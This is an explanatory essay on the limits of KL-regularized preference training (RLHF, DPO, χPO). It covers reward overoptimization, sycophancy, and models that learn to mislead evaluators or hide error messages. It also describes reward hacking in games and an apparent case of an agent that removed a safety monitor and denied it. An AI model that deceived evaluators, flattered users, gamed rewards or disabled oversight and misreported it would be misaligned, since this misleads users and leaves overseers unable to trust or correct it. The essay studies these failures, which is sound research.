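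They ran three rounds of this on models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, using the same original preference data as offline DPO and no extra external labels. The iterative version performed better at both sizes. The separate preference model was also more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on newly generated responses, although both started from the same checkpoint. This agrees with Shi's finding that reward models learn more from limited data. However, a larger reward model both supplied the original labels and evaluated the results, which could favor a method that trains its own reward model.

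If the preference model is what helps, developers may not need the repeated rounds. Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained a preference model once and had the policy match its estimated probabilities, such as 0.7, instead of all-or-nothing labels. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. It also softens the one-sided labels that remove the reference's influence in DPO, but it requires a separately trained preference model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

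## When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

PPO and DPO both increase a reward, explicit or implicit, that is meant to represent what people want. A higher reward can fail to bring a better answer for two reasons. The learned reward may mispredict which answers raters would prefer, especially when the answers are unlike those in the training data. Raters may also prefer answers that don't serve them, because they miss an error, see only part of what happened or like being agreed with. A more accurate reward model would fix the wrong predictions, but it would reproduce the raters' mistakes more faithfully.

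### The rise and fall of the gold score

Checking a learned reward against people's judgments throughout training would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from their starting point.

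The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling:  gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning:  gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The initial policy scores zero. The coefficient a reflects the early gains, and b reflects how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL weight.) Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula is unreliable very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

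The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, a divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

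Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and luck, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from the policy leaving the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

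### Whether the KL penalty does more than stop training early

Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, as stopping training sooner would.

The penalty raised the proxy score at any given divergence. This agrees with the theory, in which the tilted policy has the highest learned reward of any policy at its distance from the reference. But the gold score didn't rise with it, so the gap between them widened. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and it comes from a single combination of model sizes. Still, it is good evidence against the idea that the penalty corrects a faulty reward rather than limiting how far the policy follows it.

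Fresh labels may help more. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times during optimization, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of b · d · ln k. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the team tested.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in average true reward can't exceed:

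σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

At first, the highest possible gain grows with the square root of the divergence K, as in Gao's experiments. Once K passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Ten times as many comparisons therefore add only about 2.3 nats to the useful divergence. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the highest possible gain by about 38%.

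They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. However, the formula describes a plateau and doesn't explain why quality should fall. It also assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalize between similar texts, sometimes wrongly.

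### The same curve without a reward model

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a different loss on the same implicit rewards, at seven values of β. Since there was no gold model, they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset.

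Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fit this pattern well. With a weak KL constraint, most models peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately. Of the methods tested, IPO was the least prone to overoptimization. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so length can't be the whole explanation.

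For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries, so this usual training measurement was little help in detecting the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the losses don't control responses outside the dataset, which also lets DPO favor answers nobody compared.

### When rare errors are enormous

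The KL penalty could fail even worse if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

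Suppose an answer's learned reward is its true quality plus an independent error, and the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A new policy gives answers with errors above t a total probability of 10/t and otherwise keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities.

| Error threshold t | Share of such answers under the reference | Share under the new policy | KL divergence | Gain in learned reward |
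|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | About 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | About 15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | About 15 |

As the threshold rises, the favored answers become rarer but their errors become larger, so the gain stays the same. True quality doesn't improve, because the policy selects only for error. A larger β doesn't prevent this, since a higher threshold can always make the penalty negligible. In the exact solution, Z is infinite and no best policy exists. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

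The result shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them. Language models also have a limited response length, so the number of possible responses is finite and the reward is bounded. The result's practical relevance depends on whether the reward behaves as if it were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for strings that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score unusually highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02. This suggests catastrophic failure of this kind was not a practical problem for these reward models. Developers can also rule it out by using a bounded reward, although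 a bound could distort tasks in which very large gains or losses matter.

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is unbounded, lowering β improves true quality without limit. This makes the decline in Gao's experiments puzzling. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. For instance, if a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers, even without a heavy tail.

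### A stronger penalty

A penalty that grows faster than KL would make rare answers harder to exploit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · sum over all y of π_ref(y) · ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )²

Squaring the ratio puts a very large penalty on raising a rare answer's probability by a large factor. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, the χ² divergence is about 50,000, while the KL divergence is 0.15.

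The χPO method changes one line of DPO. The implicit reward β · ln z becomes β · (z + ln z), where z is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The corresponding objective penalizes both χ² and KL divergence. If the reward model overrates a very rare answer by 1 at β = 0.1, that answer becomes about 9 times as likely, compared with about 22,000 times as likely with the KL penalty alone.

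Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reference policy that gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other answers are so rare that the dataset omits both. One is worth 1 and the other nothing, but the reward model mixes them up. All remaining answers are worth nothing. If each rare answer has a reference probability of 0.5%, the exact solutions are:

| Policy | Decent answer | Overrated rare answer | Average true reward |
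|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| χ² and KL penalties, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, training makes the policy worse than the reference. Raising β helps, but no value of β gives an average true reward above about 0.42.

χPO's guarantee compares its policy with any other policy π and depends on how well the data cover π. Let C be the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over answers drawn from π, which is close to 1 when π stays near the reference. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, the true reward of χPO's policy falls short of π's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). χPO's policy should therefore be nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. For methods such as DPO, the error can depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent.

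This guarantee requires Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a network that can represent the solution. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that developers don't know. Huang and colleagues tested the method by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
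|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual settings, in the first row, the methods performed equally well within the margin of error. χPO didn't produce a clearly better model than well-tuned DPO, but it deteriorated much less when training ran too long or β was too small. It also couldn't be expected to correct the raters' mistakes, because the "true reward" in the guarantee is whatever explains their choices.

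### Answers that convince without being correct

The gold model in Gao's experiments both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the labels were correct by construction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what they want.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured that mismatch on tasks with known answers. The models had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, while another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

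The question-answering models used either a task-specific reward model, trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, or a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, the team had too few human labels, so it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
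|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose above 50%, which is worse than guessing.

After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test the evaluators devised while failing the full set. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluators' tests, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

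Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the problem and that the training algorithm was working properly. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may be a different size in other settings. But a company that measured only approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

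### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time wouldn't help a rater who can't see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A rater who sees no error has to guess whether anything went wrong.

Suppose a rater values a successful installation at 1 and a failed one at −1. On seeing a clean log, the rater believes there is an 80% chance of success, so they rate the log 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They rate a log with a visible error message −1. Hiding the message after a failure therefore raises the learned reward by 1.6, even though the software still doesn't work. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy would multiply the reference policy's odds of hiding the message by almost 9 million, so the KL penalty would do little to prevent this unless the reference policy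 almost never hid errors.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to how good the raters believe each outcome is. With unlimited data, standard RLHF then learns a reward for how good the outcome looks. They prove that if what happened determines what the rater sees, a policy that maximizes this reward is either truly optimal or fails in at least one of two ways. It may make the rater overestimate its results more than the best policy would, as in the hidden-error example. Or it may sacrifice some real value to make its good work more visible, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail.

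More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix either failure, because these raters already judge consistently from what they see. If developers knew exactly what raters believed on seeing each log, they could sometimes infer the true reward, but in other cases several rewards would explain the same choices. A small experiment suggests that modeling these beliefs can help. Showing raters the full logs is simpler when the logs are short enough to read.

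### Why a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known case of a deployed model pleasing people against their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and more willing to validate users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

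*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The update combined several changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause, but the account shows how user approval can rise while a model gives worse advice.

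Many studies have measured sycophancy without establishing its cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) therefore analyzes how preference optimization can increase it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when agreeing with the user already correlates with higher reward among the base model's answers, because training strengthens that correlation.

The tilted policy shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.41. The trained policy then agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. If raters had slightly preferred corrections instead, the same training would have made the model less sycophantic.

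*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because pairwise choices can't separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. This is true if the additional labels come from raters with the same bias. But raters who know the facts could consistently choose the correction, and developers could create pairs that contrast polite corrections with flattering mistakes. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a small bias in the labels can become a large bias in the policy.

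### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, which gives them more ways to score well without doing what the user asked. The problem predates today's language models. Wen and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues both cite *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016), which describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target, but it did not finish the course.

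Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gave a much broader warning in the essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Training works best for goals that are easy to measure, so as AI systems take on more of society's work, the measured results could keep improving while what people care about gets worse. Wen and colleagues cite the essay for a related worry, that RLHF might lead people to believe they control AI when they don't.

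Neither the boat race nor the essay shows that the KL-regularized objective itself causes cheating. The boat's reward came from the game, not from a model of human preferences, and the essay is about optimizing measurable goals in general. To find out how much the objective contributes, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards and values of β, then compare how often each copy cheats.

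## What the formula has no term for

Even with an error-free reward model, raters who never missed a fact, and a training method that found the exact optimum, the formula would leave some questions about alignment unanswered. The policy takes a prompt and gives a response, the reward turns the two into one number, and the objective averages the results over a fixed set of prompts, so anything that doesn't change these quantities can't affect the objective.

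### Policies that score the same

The formula has no term for why a model gives a response. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide loan applications. Two models make identical decisions throughout training, but one uses the applicant's income and the other uses their address, which happens to track income in the training data. Both models assign the same probability to any given response, so they earn the same reward and have the same KL divergence from the reference model. An applicant whom the second model rejects because of their address still has grounds for complaint, even if a fair process would have rejected them too.

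Why a model responds as it does also affects how it responds to unfamiliar prompts. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Pursuing the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward in training, so even a perfect reward couldn't have separated the two goals. Similarly, if every training prompt is in English, a language model might learn to refuse all requests for phishing emails or only those written in English, and the objective would have the same value in both cases.

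Other effects depend on many responses taken together. Suppose ten quiet beaches are equally good, and the reference model recommends each of them 10% of the time. One trained policy sends everybody to the same beach, while another picks the beach according to how the user words the question, which spreads visitors evenly across all ten. Raters like every recommendation equally. For any one prompt, each policy names a single beach, so both have a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The objective therefore has the same value for both policies, even though the first leaves its users on a crowded beach. Each response gets its score before anyone acts on it and without regard to what the model tells other people.

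A response can also change the person who judges it. A voter might ask how to vote on a new tax. One policy explains how the tax would affect the things the voter cares about. Another persuades the voter to care about different things, then recommends a vote based on those. If the voter is equally pleased either way, and the two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the objective doesn't distinguish between the policies. The reward records the voter's verdict after reading the response, but not the standards they held before. Ji and colleagues treat interference with the process that generates rewards, including human feedback, as a special case of reward hacking called reward tampering. But this label only helps if we know which influence is improper, since a good teacher also changes what students value.

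The formula also gives rules no special standing, because breaking one only lowers a score. Suppose an ordinary answer scores 1 and an answer that reveals a stranger's medical record scores −10. A policy that never reveals a record has an average reward of 1. A policy that reveals one in every thousand answers has the same average if its other answers score about 1.011. If the two policies also have the same KL divergence, they are equally good under the objective, although few people would accept the leaks in return for slightly better answers. If a leak scored −1,000 instead, the policies would still be tied if the other answers scored about 2.

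### A broader definition

Ji and colleagues define alignment more broadly, as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and name four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Interpretability concerns the loan model's reasons, and robustness concerns what happens when the coin moves. The formula also has no term for controllability, which means roughly that people can direct and correct a system. Two models could answer every training prompt identically and still differ in whether they let an operator shut them down.

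Ji and colleagues also divide the work into forward alignment, which trains the system, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence about the trained system and governs its use. RLHF belongs to learning from feedback, one of the four research areas in their survey. That area takes up about 16 pages, and the other three (distribution shift, assurance and governance) about 25.

A definition this broad is harder to use in training because it doesn't specify how much of one objective to give up for another, whereas β sets the tradeoff between reward and divergence. But developers who followed the broader definition would have a reason to keep examining a model after its reward stopped rising.

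The technique surveys mostly suggest research that keeps the formula. Wang and colleagues name seven directions for future research, which cover evaluation, types of feedback, larger models, faster training, when to stop, and merging supervised fine-tuning with preference training. All seven concern how to optimize the objective or measure the result. Zeng and colleagues invite signal-processing researchers to contribute methods for inverse problems, noise removal and robust estimation. Liu and colleagues treat even reward hacking as an optimization challenge.

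Raheja and Pochhi come closer to questioning the form of the objective, because their open problems include conflicts between several aims. These lists don't show that their authors consider other questions unimportant. But a student who used Wang's list as a guide to the field would learn many ways to improve the optimizer without being prompted to ask about the loan model's reasons.

### Preferences, values and roles

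A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong target, however accurately a reward represents them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize a cluster of views they call "preferentist". These views hold that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences and that rational agents maximize expected utility, so an aligned system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

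Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that a preference contains very little information, because it ranks one option above another but omits the reason. Someone may choose an answer because it is honest, funny or short, and each reason would lead to different choices in other cases. They argue that people construct preferences from values like these, so a system has to understand the values to predict what people would endorse in a new situation. They suggest modeling human decisions in three steps, in which a person judges the options on each value separately, combines the judgments where possible, and then chooses.

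A person's judgments about different values don't always combine into an overall preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, an extra $100 for moving would make moving preferable, but someone torn between freedom and security would probably still have no preference. No single score can represent this, because with equal scores the $100 would decide the choice, and with unequal scores the person would already have a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in practice.

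The argument is sound, but it weakens the formula less than it first seems to, because the reward scores the assistant's response, not the two countries. Raters could give the highest score to a response that explains what each choice involves and leaves the decision to the user. Whether they do depends largely on what developers ask them to judge.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should ask whether an AI system fulfills its role well. A good assistant, in their account, doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants, and it admits when options are hard to compare. It lets a person's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse a request to harm others. They think the people affected should negotiate these standards, which can differ between kinds of AI system.

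Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF already works partly in this way. Its raters usually judge things such as how well a response follows an instruction or whether it is harmful, and rarely report what they would personally enjoy, so their choices are evidence about a standard. The paper illustrates the difference between such a standard and personal taste with users who say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. These users may be describing their tastes accurately, but that doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories, because copyright holders also have a claim.

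This is the most useful part of the argument because it changes what r stands for without changing the mathematics. If r estimates how well a response meets a standard, a popular but improper response no longer deserves a high reward. Developers can also check raters' work against the standard, which they can't do when r estimates only what raters like.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they can't give a definitive account of the standards and that society will have to settle them collectively, so disagreements about preferences could become disagreements about norms. They suggest training assistants to comply with human judgments of good assistance, using methods that include RLHF, which would apply the old formula to the new target. They also accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving math homework, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality.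 They question whether such rewards can guide an assistant that helps one person with everything over many years.

### Whether the formula can be extended

The formula excludes almost no behavior until developers supply r. For any policy π that gives every response some probability, setting r to π's implicit reward from DPO, β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], makes the tilted policy equal to π. Some reward therefore makes whatever behavior people want on the training prompts optimal, but some reward also does this for a policy that usually lies to its users. Defenders of the formula can reply that r could encode anything in principle, but that generality is not evidence that the formula captures alignment.

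The reply also doesn't cover the two loan models, which no reward of this type can separate because they give the same responses to the same prompts. A reward could spread visitors across the ten beaches by favoring different beaches for different wordings of the question. But someone would have to work out the right spread in advance, and the scores would no longer measure how good each recommendation is. Developers could compute a reward from the model's internal activations, or from all its answers together, but that would change the formula's inputs.

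Adding training prompts helps with unfamiliar situations. If the coin had appeared in different places during training, the reward would have distinguished between the two goals. This works only for differences that developers think to include.

Constraints are a better way to represent rules. A method called Safe RLHF uses separate comparisons to train a reward for helpfulness and a cost, c, for harm. Leaving out the KL penalty, it aims at the following:

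maximize over π:  E[ r(x, y) ]  subject to  E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

In training, the policy maximizes r − λc, and the multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit d. Unlike in the original objective, no amount of helpfulness can make up for exceeding the limit. But the limit applies to an average, so if c is 1 for a leaked medical record and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.001, a policy that leaks one record per thousand answers is acceptable. It would even beat a policy that never leaks if its other answers earned enough extra reward. Setting d to zero would rule out leaks on the training prompts, provided the cost model recognizes them. Even then, the constraint doesn't specify who may waive the rule, such as a patient asking for their own file.

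Developers can also treat a whole conversation, or everything an agent does during a task, as the response. The reward is then either the sum of scores for each step or a single score at the end, and the user's next message can depend on what the model has said. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that sums of rewards can't easily express values that extend over time, such as keeping a promise, unless each step's input includes the relevant history. This is less of a problem for a chatbot, whose prompt usually contains the conversation so far. A reward covering a whole session could also reflect whether a program still works at the end, but not what happens after scoring stops.

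But it can give the policy a stronger incentive to change the person who judges it. Suppose an assistant chooses news articles for a user for ten weeks, and the user will come to enjoy angry articles after reading enough of them.

| Articles and standard | Week 1 | Each later week | Ten-week total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, user's ratings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Angry, user's ratings at the time | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
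| Angry, by the user's original tastes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

An objective that covers only the first week favors balanced articles. Over ten weeks, if the KL penalties are equal, the objective favors angry ones, because changing the user's tastes raises later rewards. Scoring by the user's original tastes would remove this incentive, but it would also count against an assistant that taught someone to enjoy classical music. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes of this kind.

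A survey of techniques doesn't have to define the whole goal of alignment, but it then shouldn't present a higher reward at a given divergence as progress on every goal in its introduction.

### A target written in words

OpenAI, the developer of InstructGPT, describes its own target differently in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The version of October 29, 2026 lists five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand intentions and values as well as instructions, so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

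Instructions are one kind of evidence of what someone wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticizes models that follow instructions only literally or optimize "for immediate approval", and also warns against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision.

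The Spec covers several things the formula leaves out. Under it, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. Its rules also have different levels of authority. According to Mowshowitz, users can explicitly override some principles, context can outweigh the weakest defaults, and root-level instructions come only from the Spec itself. The October update moved the control of side effects from root level to user level, which Mowshowitz regrets. People can debate this change because it is written down, but they might not notice a similar shift inside a reward model.

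Words also leave more room for interpretation than an equation does. Mowshowitz points out that the five values frequently conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Writing down a target also doesn't ensure that a model meets it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

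Developers still have to turn the document into something they can test. For an earlier version, OpenAI sampled a model's response to a conversation and gave it to an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, whose instructions included the Spec. The company checked the grading criteria against hypothetical responses that people had labeled compliant or noncompliant. This test again takes a prompt and a response and returns a judgment. A grader given only the agent's denial would have no information about the monitor, so it would also need a record of what the agent did. Some of the Spec can't be tested on responses at all. OpenAI notes in *our approach to the model spec* that the Spec includes commitments about training intent and deployment, which go beyond directly measurable model behavior.
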